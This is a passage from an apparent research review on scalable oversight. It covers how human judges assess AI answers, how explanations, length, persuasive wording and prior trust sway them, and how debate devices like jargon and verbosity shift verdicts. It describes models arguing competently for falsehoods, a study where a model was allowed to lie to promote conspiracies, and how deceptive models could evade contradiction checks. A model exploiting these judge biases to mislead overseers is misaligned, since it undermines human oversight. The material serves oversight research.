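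Adding the verdict and explanation to the passages mainly made people more willing to agree. Sensitivity, calculated from the group averages, is about 0.91 with the passages alone and 0.95 with all three, while the response criterion moves from about 0.35 to 0.65, further towards acceptance. This is what we would expect if the explanation convinced people without exposing flaws. But the evidence is thin, because each group judged only about 70 claims on which ChatGPT was wrong, and neither change in agreement was statistically significant. The experiment also had no group that saw the verdict without an explanation, so the verdict may account for some or all of the effect.

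Participants' comments show more directly how people caught mistakes. Those who saw only the verdict and explanation most often rejected a wrong verdict because they noticed a contradiction within the explanation (40.7% of such cases). One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader could see the mistake without knowing anything about Hughes, which is the kind of check the verifiability account requires. Other participants said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic, or because the explanation quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

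The two-sided explanations reduced overreliance. Agreement with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts fell from 65% to 44%, but agreement with its right verdicts also fell, from 87% to 73%. Both changes were significant. The participants had no verdict to follow, so many chose whichever explanation seemed stronger. Sometimes the choice was easy because ChatGPT failed to argue for the wrong side and gave the same answer twice. In other cases it argued competently for a falsehood. One claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated this in the supporting explanation and correctly ranked him fifth in the opposing one. Readers could see where the two explanations disagreed, but they couldn't tell from either one which was right. People with two-sided explanations did not do significantly better than people who only read the passages.

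### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

People may also take the amount of text as a sign that the AI knows its subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice ones on academic and professional subjects or short trivia ones. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only about 50% to 63% of the time.

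They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the ratings of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach the reader.

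In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and the degree of certainty it expressed. The shortest version, with a median of nine words, stated only the answer and a degree of certainty, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Short explanations added a brief reason. Long ones had median lengths of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

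People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and more confident still when the explanations were long, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their separation score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about four to one. Both scores are close to guessing, perhaps partly because the researchers assigned "sure" and "not sure" regardless of the model's actual confidence, so these words misled people as often as they informed them. Length may not have the same effect when two debaters compete.

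Explanations can also make people feel that they understand the AI better than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study was small and tested whether people could predict the model's answers, not whether they could judge if those answers were right, but it found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

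### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Longer explanations are often more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive explanations were while keeping their length roughly constant. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group got no explanation. The other groups also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which always supported GPT-4o's prediction. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

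The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but accuracy was similar in all four groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect that fell just short of significance, and the increase tapered off with extremely persuasive ones.

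In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on the AI's wrong predictions had risen as much as reliance on its right ones, and in some cases more. About 31% of people outperformed the AI with neutral explanations and 30% with the prediction alone, compared with 22.5% with mild persuasion and 23.8% with extreme persuasion. These differences were not significant, so they are only weak evidence that persuasive wording does harm.

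The comparison group in this study saw the AI's prediction, unlike the one in Si and colleagues' study, so the increase in agreement must come from the explanation and not from learning the AI's answer. The lack of any gain in accuracy also fits the verifiability account, because participants could already see every fact in the explanation, and none of these facts settled whether the student had passed.

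The result for the extreme-persuasion explanations is harder to interpret. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write them in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style", and one described a woman "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Marusich and colleagues caution that this condition varied more than persuasiveness, because its language was also exaggerated and manipulative. Participants may have agreed less because they found the style absurd or suspicious. A stronger argument in plain language might have had a different effect.

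In conversation, language models can change people's minds in either direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The researchers allowed the model to lie. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, large changes of belief were more common when it argued against the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. The participants were not judging an answer to a question, so the study is better evidence about the power of fluent argument than about explanations.

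### Explanations beside the evidence

If checking matters most, giving people the AI's sources should help, at least if the sources are short enough to read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI system's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the system had relied on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the system was more or less certain, and a third received no explanation.

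The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict. When the verdict was right, people used it 76% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 71% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 73% with neither. When it was wrong, the figures were 39%, 32% and 36%. The study found no improvement in people's ability to spot wrong verdicts and no general rise in acceptance like the one Marusich and colleagues saw. But it could have missed a moderate effect. The difference between 39% and 36% (four points before rounding) has a margin of error of about eight points either way if every decision is treated as independent.

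Participants reported relying on the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than on any other source of information, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Some participants said that comparing the explanation with the evidence helped them find errors in the AI's logic.

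Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI's verdicts successfully whether or not they had an explanation. This may be true, but the experiment cannot establish it without a comparison group that lacked the evidence. The result is also hard to compare with others because participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so someone who thought the verdict was probably right could still decline to use it. The researchers adopted these options after they asked early participants to judge the claims as true or false and found that they focused on the evidence and ignored the AI.

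The effort of checking could explain why explanations did little harm here but more in the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues. In that study, participants who received both an explanation and the evidence had ten passages to read, averaging 188 words each. Warren and colleagues showed two documents in the same window, with explanations that pointed to specific parts of them. But the two studies also used different claims, models and response options, and the passages-only group in the study by Si and colleagues never saw a verdict. An experiment that varied only the length of the evidence would test this better.

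### Findings that verifiability does not explain

The verifiability account explains why many explanations fail to help, but not why some make people accept more wrong answers. On that account, an explanation a judge cannot check is only useless to her, and she could ignore it. Yet Bansal and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong recommendations, and exploratory results from Marusich and colleagues suggest the same. People must be treating the explanation as evidence that the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention two older proposals, that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust and that it fixes people's attention on the AI's prediction.

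The cost-of-checking account can accommodate the first of these proposals if we treat the error rate $e$ in the inequality $eB > k$ as the judge's own estimate, which a fluent explanation may lower. Suppose the explanation reduces the cost of a check from 3 cents to 1 cent, but also persuades her that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time instead of 20%. She now expects to lose only half a cent by accepting the answer, so even a 1-cent check doesn't seem worthwhile. An explanation could therefore make an answer easier to check and still make people less likely to check it. None of these studies measured both quantities, so this is a conjecture.

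Neither account predicts the effect of length. A long explanation usually takes more effort to check than a short one, and a judge who gave up because of that effort should be about as confident as someone who saw only the answer. But participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were more confident. They seem to have used length itself as a cue.

Steyvers and colleagues also found an improvement in judgement that did not depend on checking. They reanalysed their second experiment, keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" accompanied doubtful answers and "I am sure" accompanied the answers most likely to be right. People who read these responses were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read ordinary explanations. This was a simulation using existing data rather than a new experiment,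 but the improvement appeared for all three models.

The matched wording improved participants' ratings by showing them how much to trust each answer, but it gave them no new way to verify the answers and did not help them find the correct one when the model was wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. A rater who only has to approve or reject an answer could still benefit, since she can reject a doubtful answer without knowing the right one. But she would have to rely on the model to report its confidence honestly, which she can't check by reading its explanation.

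## Prior beliefs and deference to an AI that is usually right

A judge who can't tell how confident the model is in a particular answer may still know how often its answers have been right in the past. If it has been right 75% of the time, she has a reason to accept its next answer before she reads a word of it. This starting expectation is her *prior*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, tells her how to combine her prior with whatever she notices in the answer:

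$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid E)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Here $E$ is the evidence. An AI that is right 75% of the time is right three times for every time it is wrong, so the prior odds are 3 to 1.

Suppose the code rater spots a contradiction in the model's explanation. In this invented example, such contradictions appear in 40% of the model's wrong explanations, but also in 20% of its right ones, because some are badly worded. The contradiction is twice as common when the answer is wrong, so the odds that the answer is right fall from 3:1 to 3:2. That is still a 60% chance, so she should accept the answer. If only 10% of right explanations contained such contradictions, the odds would fall to 3:4, a 43% chance, and she should reject it. She should reject an answer from this AI only if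 the evidence against it is more than three times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one.

This threshold assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If accepting faulty code does three times as much damage as rejecting working code, any evidence against the answer justifies rejecting it. The threshold also rises as the AI improves. When the AI is right 95% of the time, the prior odds are 19 to 1. If the judge then finds a contradiction of a kind that is four times as common in wrong explanations as in right ones, the answer still has an 83% chance of being right. A sensible judge will therefore accept some wrong answers from a good AI that she would have rejected from a worse one.

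The same threshold applies to all of a judge's rejections taken together. If the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, a judge who rejects a share $H$ of its wrong answers and a share $F$ of its right ones is more accurate than the AI alone only if

$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

To be more accurate than if she accepted every answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time, a judge must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she rejects right ones. Judge B only just managed this, rejecting 40% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones.

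Deference becomes bias when it goes beyond what the AI's record and the evidence warrant. A judge may overestimate the record, for instance by treating an AI that is right 75% of the time as if it were right 90% of the time. She may also count the record twice. Suppose she finds the contradiction that is four times as common in wrong explanations, but decides she has probably misunderstood because the AI is usually right. She then treats the contradiction as only 2 to 1 evidence of an error, weighs it against prior odds of 3 to 1 that the AI is right, and accepts the answer. The prior odds already included the AI's record, and she used it again to weaken the evidence.

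Researchers can't tell from a single verdict which of these has happened, because even a judge who reasons perfectly will accept some wrong answers. They need many verdicts and a way to work out how strong the evidence was.

### Agreeing with the conclusion

A judge may also have a prior belief about an argument's conclusion, whoever makes the argument. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments on this by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, published in *Cognition*. American participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of an argument about each. The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

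In the first experiment, people rated the good arguments higher, but their agreement with the conclusion affected ratings about three times as much as argument quality did. The second experiment gave the same result, whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

The ratio of three varies between studies. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, ran the task with 152 people and a six-point scale of quality. Ratings differed by 1.95 points between the two ends of the belief scale, and good arguments were rated 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority, a ratio of about 1.3. In a study of 112 people by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, the corresponding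 differences were 1.2 and 0.68 points. These ratios compare the largest possible difference in belief with the difference in quality that the researchers built into the arguments, so belief would look less important if the bad arguments were worse.

In both studies, belief changed the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. People who agreed with a conclusion rated every argument for it higher, but they could still tell good arguments from bad ones about as well as people who disagreed. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in response criterion rather than sensitivity.

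People were not necessarily being irrational. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues cite a Bayesian model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior beliefs should affect how good an argument seems. Someone who has read a lot about gun laws, for example, may have good reason to find one statistic more credible than another. The researchers tested a related explanation, that an argument people agree with seems stronger than it is because it brings supporting facts to mind. If so, people should be quicker to think they recognise statements that fit their beliefs, including ones they never saw. A surprise memory test did not consistently show this pattern.

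For each topic in the *Cognition* paper, the researchers wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument from essentially the same sentences, some supporting the conclusion and some opposing it. The two arguments had the sentences in a different order and reached opposite conclusions. Left-leaning participants preferred the left-leaning argument and right-leaning participants preferred the right-leaning one, which is harder to defend as good reasoning. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) also found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes to immigrants.

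Replacing the human judge with a model may not avoid the problem. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges to rate how persuasive arguments were. Even when told to judge rhetoric alone, the judges gave a bare assertion 6 or 7 out of 7 if it matched the view they had acquired in training, and gave a well-made argument against that view 1 or 2.

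People care about abortion and gun control and already have opinions on them, whereas the code rater has no opinion about how a program should compare dates. Her prior comes almost entirely from what she knows about the model, so experiments with a model that is usually right are closer to her situation than experiments on political issues.

### The 2022 experiment and its reanalysis

At first, it seemed that people could do better than simply defer to an AI, even with little help. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant built by Anthropic. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

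| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People did much better with the model than they or the model did alone. They credited this to how they questioned the model. On the exam questions, they asked for particular facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not affect the rest of the conversation. They also asked the model about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether its answers were consistent.

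Bowman and colleagues presented the result as a proof of concept and did not claim that chatting with a model would be enough to supervise more capable ones. Some participants accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible. The experimenters also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which methods worked and how far to trust the model. Supervisors can't learn this way when the correct answers are unknown.

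Recchia and colleagues later obtained the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, longer conversations went with worse answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If skilful questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations might be expected to go with better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest a less encouraging explanation, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

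By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole result on the exam questions. Suppose each participant either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57% alone, a participant would have to know about 43% of the answers. If she then accepted the model's answer on every other question, and the model was right on 57% of those, she would score about 76%, close to the actual 75%.

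This doesn't prove that participants used the strategy. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern in the transcripts even if the questioning helped. The calculation also assumes that people always knew when they were right, and that the model was no more accurate on the questions they knew than on the others. On the reading task, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 77% that people achieved, and Recchia and colleagues found no relation there between conversation length and accuracy. They note that the strategy would have been little help when nobody had time to read the story. Participants in that task reported verifying the model's answers by asking it for quotations and checking them against the text.

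If people did rely on the strategy for the exam questions, the gain will shrink as models improve. Let $k$ be the share of answers a person knows and $m$ the model's accuracy. By deferring on everything she doesn't know, she scores

$$k + (1-k)m = m + k(1-m)$$

so her contribution is $k(1-m)$. With $k$ at 43%, she adds about 18 points to a model that is right 57% of the time, but only about 2 points to one that is right 95% of the time.

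The supervisor would still catch 43% of the better model's mistakes if they were spread randomly across the questions. But if the model improves on the questions she can already answer, its remaining mistakes will mostly be on questions she knows nothing about. Once it correctly answers every question she can answer, she will defer on every question it gets wrong and catch none of its mistakes.

### Questioning the model on unfamiliar subjects

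For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which this strategy would be of little use. They gave each of 192 people four two-option questions, one each from medicine, Lojban and two areas of law. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

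Participants gave a first probability, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final probability. They could not look anything up elsewhere. The instructions described the questioning methods that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer.

The researchers predicted that people helped by the model would beat the model alone. Instead, these people scored 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. The group that saw the two arguments scored 73% and the group that didn't see them scored 69%, but the benefit from the arguments was not significant in the planned test. Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model.

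The arguments made people follow the model less closely. On average, someone who began by giving the model's answer a 50% chance of being right would have moved to about 83% after the conversation without the arguments, but only to about 74% with them. The researchers also predicted that the arguments would help people move further towards right answers than wrong ones, but the data did not support this. On this measure, the arguments seem to have made people more cautious about the model in general, but no better at spotting its mistakes.

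In a more encouraging exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no corresponding drop in accuracy when it was right. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit with LLM judges, but the judges' accuracy fell when the model was right. The 2026 conference version of Recchia and colleagues' paper shortens this study to a preliminary experiment and omits the exploratory result.

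In a planned secondary analysis, the group given both arguments also had a worse Brier score, 0.376 compared with 0.329. The other group gained by deferring to a model that was usually right, so this difference doesn't show that the arguments harmed people's judgement.

Across both groups, participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers read these 72 conversations and found that in 20, the model had switched to the right answer and kept to it, so the participant could have succeeded simply by agreeing. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. In most of the rest, participants had learned nothing useful or had entered the opposite of what they meant.

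Participants therefore departed from the model's original answer in about 38% of the cases where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they also departed from it in about 18% of the cases where it was right. The ratio between these rates is about 2 to 1, but participants needed more than 3 to 1 to improve on the model. They could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

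The method that worked best also depends on the model's weaknesses. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions will fail against a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

Telling people about a bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on how closely they followed the model. But the bonus was unusual. Participants could earn £6 only if their way of questioning the model, when GPT-3.5 imitated it on other questions, raised its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and nobody achieved this. The result provides little evidence about what would happen if judges earned money for being right.

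### When the AI is better than the person

A person and an AI together often do worse than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

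The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better, but usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better. One possible reason, based on the inequality above, is that people have to be increasingly selective about when they overrule the AI as it becomes more accurate, yet they may be no better at recognising its mistakes.

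*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether experience of the subject helps, by comparing 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific. After a short training module, participants decided whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 labelled each piece of praise as effective or not, and the researchers arranged for 80% of the labels shown to be right. To be more accurate than GPT-4, participants had to reject its wrong labels at more than four times the rate at which they rejected its right ones.

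The table compares rounds in which participants saw the label but no explanation with rounds in which the label was hidden. Where the label was hidden, "disagreed" means only that a participant's answer differed from GPT-4's.

| | Tutors, label hidden | Tutors, label shown | Others, label hidden | Others, label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Disagreed with wrong labels | 48.4% | 34.0% | 46.4% | 24.5% |
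| Disagreed with right labels | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |

The tutors overruled GPT-4 more often than people with no tutoring experience did, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Since it was usually right, the people with no tutoring experience scored higher by deferring more. Their lead in accuracy was significant when averaged over all the conditions, but not with the label alone. Nobody came close to the four-to-one ratio, and both groups scored below GPT-4's 80%.

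Chen and colleagues describe this as experts relying too little on the AI and novices relying too much. But the tutors were no more accurate than the others when the label was hidden, so they were not experts on this task. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. The study shows that people with professional experience may defer less even when their experience doesn't make them more accurate, but it can't show how judges who do know more would behave.

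The figures also provide a rough test of whether people's deference was reasonable. Taking GPT-4's record into account should change a judge's response criterion but not her sensitivity. However, sensitivity, calculated from the group averages, fell when the label appeared, from 0.63 to 0.41 for the tutors and from 0.67 to 0.42 for the others. The label may have changed how people read the praise, or made them read it less carefully.

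This calculation is only suggestive, because averages understate sensitivity if some people always follow the AI and others ignore it, and each person saw only four wrong labels per condition. The researchers also made sure that GPT-4 was right on the first five tasks, which may have led people to trust it more than it deserved. But the calculation does show that the two groups were about equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones and differed in how readily they overruled GPT-4.

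### Research after seeing the answer

The participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study had no independent source to check the model against. In the second study, the 106 freelancers saw an answer written by GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and then did their own research online. With each answer, half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check whether the answer was right.

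The list did not help. In the main preregistered comparison, people who received it scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. Legal, medical and language specialists who reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. In an exploratory analysis, people with the list were less confident than the other group in GPT-4's right answers, but no less confident in its wrong ones.

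The paper's title refers to another exploratory finding. On average, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, but it should not have risen at all in those cases. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among a later wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer.

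Some growth in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and never does so for right ones. A judge who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right and finds no contradiction should become more confident, because the search would have exposed some wrong answers. Her odds rise from 3:1 to 5:1, or 83%, and this happens with 60% of wrong answers. For the other 40%, she finds the contradiction and her confidence drops to zero. Averaged over all wrong answers, her confidence falls from 75% to 50%.

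More generally, if a judge correctly understands how informative her evidence is, it won't on average raise her confidence in wrong answers, though it may in particular cases. So Recchia and colleagues' participants must have been more reassured by their research than they should have been, unless the 12 wrong answers were unusually hard to disprove.

The reasons they gave support this interpretation. They often said that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and so became more sure of it. Some had read about a legal rule or a medical condition but couldn't tell whether it settled the question. One person, who reported making no progress on a legal question, sided with the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct". Taken alone, that reason is ordinary Bayesian deference, but an unsuccessful search doesn't justify more confidence than the AI's record already did.

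Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any claim leading up to it. This is plausible, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. In one of their examples, GPT-4 correctly breaks an English sentence into its parts before it compares two Lojban translations. Someone who verified that step would have learned almost nothing about which translation was better.

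Everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't rule out that misleading online sources explain the result. If the sources were misleading on those 12 questions, people might have moved towards the wrong answer without any prompting from the AI. A better test would randomly assign people to see the AI's answer either before or after their research. If the AI's answer biases the search, people who research first should be less confident in the wrong answers when they finish researching.

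A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and scored 73% on average. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison is not conclusive. Their scores varied much more than those in the main groups, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6. Two of the ten scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have moved everyone's score towards GPT-4's own, helping the weakest participants and holding back the strongest.

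The conference version keeps this second study as its main experiment. In it, Recchia and colleagues say that their negative results apply only to the simple procedures they tested and reveal little about the prospects for scalable oversight in general. Their concern about priors also applies to more elaborate procedures, because the judges may already know the model's answer. For example, someone assessing whether a model is trustworthy knows from the start that the model claims to be, and has probably seen it be right about many other things. Recchia and colleagues call this an *implicit consultancy effect* and suggest that researchers test for it by showing judges the model's answer before the procedure begins.

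## How wording, length and order sway judges

A judge can see how long an answer is, and how fluent, technical and confident its wording is, before she knows whether it is true. Each of these features is a *cue*, which is something easy to observe that may or may not correlate with correctness. If the code rater can't follow the program, she has little to go on besides these cues and the model's record.

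Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of right explanations use the correct technical term for how a program compares text, and only 40% of wrong ones do. By Bayes' rule, seeing the term should multiply the odds that the explanation is right by 1.5, so a rater who gives it a little weight is reasoning well. Such differences are plausible among human writers, because someone who knows little about a subject will struggle to write about it at length or use its vocabulary. But a language model can write fluent, technical prose whether or not its answer is right. If the term appears in 60% of the model's right explanations and 60% of its wrong ones, it is not evidence that an explanation is right, and a rater who still relies on it makes a systematic error.

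### When length is informative

Length is sometimes a good guide to quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The longer piece was the better one in 99.3% of pairs, but the lawyers chose the better piece only 66.9% of the time. They would have been far more accurate if they had always picked the longer one. Length matched quality this closely only because of how the researchers had prompted the model, and it would be a less reliable guide if a model padded its weakest drafts.

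*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises several studies which found that people tend to choose the longer of two responses in ordinary preference data. The tendency may be small, since *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones. It is also partly reasonable, because people often want a thorough answer with supporting evidence, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out.

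Removing the influence of length can therefore do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two methods of removing it made reward models worse at predicting people's choices, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favoured the longer response. However, people's choices can differ from what is true. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that models make more factual errors as they write more, because they add more speculative details. A longer answer may still be more useful to someone who wants an overview, though less reliable if every sentence needs to be right.

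*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertively models worded their answers and found that assertiveness distorted people's judgements of the errors in them. People also preferred the more assertive answers.

### The detective debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues change verdicts by varying the wording of debates while keeping the evidence the same. Each of 369 participants read one debate, written by language models, about who had committed the crime in one of four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants had not read the story, and they earned an extra $0.50 if they chose the right side.

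In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party in a carpeted apartment. One side accuses the thief, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the other accuses an innocent man, Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. In each story, the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had been most inclined to think guilty.

Each side made three speeches, in which it set out facts, made its accusation and then replied to the other side. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but could not invent new ones. The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to include one of four devices:

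- *Anchoring* is the tendency to judge later information by what one heard first. The manipulated side organised its later arguments around the facts in its opening speech.
- *Fallacies* are errors of reasoning that a judge may overlook, such as offering only two explanations when there are more.
- *Jargon* here means legal or forensic-sounding language that adds no information.
- *Verbosity* means using more words and detail than the argument needs.

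Each story had 17 debates, for 68 in all. One debate per story used no device. For the other 16, the researchers added each of the four devices to each side in turn and wrote two versions of each combination.

### Separating influence from correctness

If judges tend to favour whichever side uses jargon, its effect on their accuracy depends on which side uses it. Adding jargon only to the side with the right answer might raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, while adding it only to the side with the wrong answer might lower accuracy to 40%. Researchers who ran only one of these experiments might wrongly conclude that jargon helps people find the truth, or that it hinders them.

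Liu and colleagues therefore predicted which side a judge would choose instead of whether she would be right. They called the side that spoke first A and the other B, and fitted this equation:

$$\text{logit } P(\text{choose A}) = a + bX$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the natural log of the odds. $X$ is $+1$ if side A has the device, $-1$ if side B has it, and 0 if neither does. The constant $a$ reflects how often judges choose A when neither side has it. A positive $b$ means that having the device makes a side more likely to be chosen. Side A defended the truth in two stories and a falsehood in the other two, and each side had the device in half of the manipulated debates. A preference for the truth therefore could not by itself produce a positive $b$.

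The fitted values were about 0.45 for $a$ and 0.37 for $b$. With these values, side A has a 69% chance of winning when it has the device and a 52% chance when side B has it. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, as the average shift towards the side with the device (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). In the manipulated debates, participants chose that side about 59% of the time.

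Judges' accuracy, calculated from the group figures, was between 51% and 52% both with and without the devices. The devices should change accuracy little in this design, because a device helps the correct side about as often as the wrong one. But judges did little better than guessing even in the unmanipulated debates. When the evidence leaves judges this unsure, a small effect of wording can decide the verdict, so the same devices might matter less on questions that judges find easier.

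The table gives the results for each device. The last column shows how many judges could say afterwards which side had used it.

| Device | Judges | Shift towards manipulated side | 95% interval | Identified that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
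| All four | 297 | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 | 30% |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but none is significant on its own, and there is no evidence that they differ from one another. The study therefore supports a claim about the devices as a group, not about jargon or length individually. The verbose arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so even a clear result for verbosity would not have isolated the effect of length.

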